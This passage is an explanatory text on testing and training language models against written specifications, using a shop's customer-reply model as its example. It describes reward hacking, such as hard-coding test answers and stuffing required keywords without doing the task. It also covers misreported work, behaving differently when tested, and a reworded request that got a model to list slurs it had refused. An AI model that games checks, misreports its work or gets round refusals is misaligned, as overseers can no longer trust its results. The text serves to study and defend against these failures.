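The shop may not need to train the model if it can put its requirements in the prompt. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested this in *Functionality Learning through Specification Instructions* (2023). They wrote a short description of each functionality in a test suite and combined the descriptions into prompts. Small models struggled to follow them. Models with more than about three billion parameters could benefit, and some of the improvement extended to functionalities that the prompt did not describe. They had looked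 for similar transfer when they trained BERT on test suites. Unlike that training, prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it can't damage the model's performance on other prompts.

People rarely write down everything they want. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models satisfied about 41% of the requirements that a prompt left out. But prompts with missing requirements were about twice as likely to get worse when developers changed the model or the wording. If the shop's current model never promises refunds, its developers may not realise they need to forbid such promises until they switch models.

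Adding every requirement to the prompt didn't reliably solve the problem, because models have trouble following many instructions at once, and some instructions compete. On FollowBench, which adds constraints one at a time, Viswanathan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied a single constraint 87.4% of the time and five together 54.4%. If each constraint failed independently at the same rate, the second figure would be about 51%. GPT-4 went from 89.2% to 75.1%, much higher than independent failures would produce. After checklist training, Qwen's figure for five constraints rose to 61.8%, so training on checks can make a model better at following a written specification.

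Developers can also train on the written specification itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples resembling an evaluation improved conduct much more when the assistant in them explained its reasons. It is unknown whether explanations would help as much with an ordinary capability such as negation. Developers could run a comparable experiment on the shop's replies by training one model on good replies alone and another on good replies with explanations of why they suit the customer, then testing both on kinds of complaint that neither had seen.

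### Passing the check without doing the task

A capable model may satisfy a check in a way that defeats the check's purpose. Programmers check a function with unit tests, which run it on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose, for example, that the shop asks a model for a function that charges £3 for delivery on orders below £20 and nothing otherwise, and tests it on orders of £5, £19.99 and £20. A function that only stores the answers for these three orders would pass every test.

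This is an old problem with finite tests, but reinforcement learning makes it worse by rewarding whatever passes. If honest attempts at a hard task pass 60% of the time and a function written to fit the tests always passes, fitting the tests earns an average reward of 1 instead of 0.6. The word-spotting classifier learned its shortcut with no concept of a test, but a language model working as an agent, which takes many steps and uses tools by itself, can read the tests and may recognise what they don't check.

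Checks on text have the same weakness. After training on constraints, one of Pyatkin and colleagues' models received a problem about the best price for flowers, with instructions to write at least 972 words, highlight some sections and include certain words. It repeated the required words in bold and never addressed the problem. When GPT-4.1 judged the models' answers without regard to the constraints, it rated them lower after training than before. In early experiments with checklists, Viswanathan and colleagues' models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The team added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly, without off-topic material.

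Pyatkin and colleagues tried a similar remedy. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S the score from a general reward model, the final reward F is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S is above a threshold;
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S is at or below it;
- V if V ≤ 0.

This largely protected the quality of ordinary answers, with an AlpacaEval score of 31.6 instead of 21.3. But most of the improvement on unseen constraints disappeared. The IFBench score was 30, compared with 25.5 before training and 44.6 after training on the constraints alone. This result came after 1,100 training steps, and a typical run took about 2,000, so longer training might have recovered some of the improvement.

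Passing checks without doing the task may be part of a broader tendency. An Alignment Forum post, *why do models task game*, reports that models that cheat more on agent tasks also make up plausible answers to impossible questions more often, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this as weak evidence, since the developers' priorities could explain both behaviors. When models misrepresented their work, their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive anyone and nothing else that would look suspicious to someone checking for cheating. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done."

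A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test. If it cheats in 2% of the cases it takes for tests and 10% of all others, its measured cheating rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, but its rate in real use is 10%. Developers take this possibility seriously. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

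### Making checks harder to game

The usual response to a gamed unit test is to keep some tests hidden. The function that contains only three delivery charges fails on a hidden test with an order of £12. IFBench applies this approach to instructions, and it revealed weaknesses that IFEval no longer showed. Hidden tests lose this advantage if developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions of a model, which selects versions that happen to suit those tests. Hidden tests also don't help much against a model that recognises when it is being tested.

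More varied checks leave fewer ways to pass without doing the task. When Moshood and colleagues tested published safety claims, Claude Opus 4.8 refused a direct request for slurs against one ethnic group, but listed them when a reworded request asked which slurs would be used against another group. It did so again in all four repeat runs. A fixed set of prompts would have missed this. For the shop's replies, varied checks would combine length limits and keywords with questions about whether the reply answers the customer, so that a list of bold words can't score well.

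Variation also produces faulty tests, which is one reason to have people check the results. In Moshood and colleagues' study, human reviewers rejected most of the failures that automatic classifiers had flagged. People also have to interpret the results. For example, one claim in the system cards was that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a case of compliance supports that claim instead of contradicting it.

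A gamed check looks like a success, so people need to read passing replies as well as failing ones to find gaming. If 5% of the shop's passing replies were gamed, its staff would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading 60 at random. At 1%, they would have to read about 300 for the same chance.
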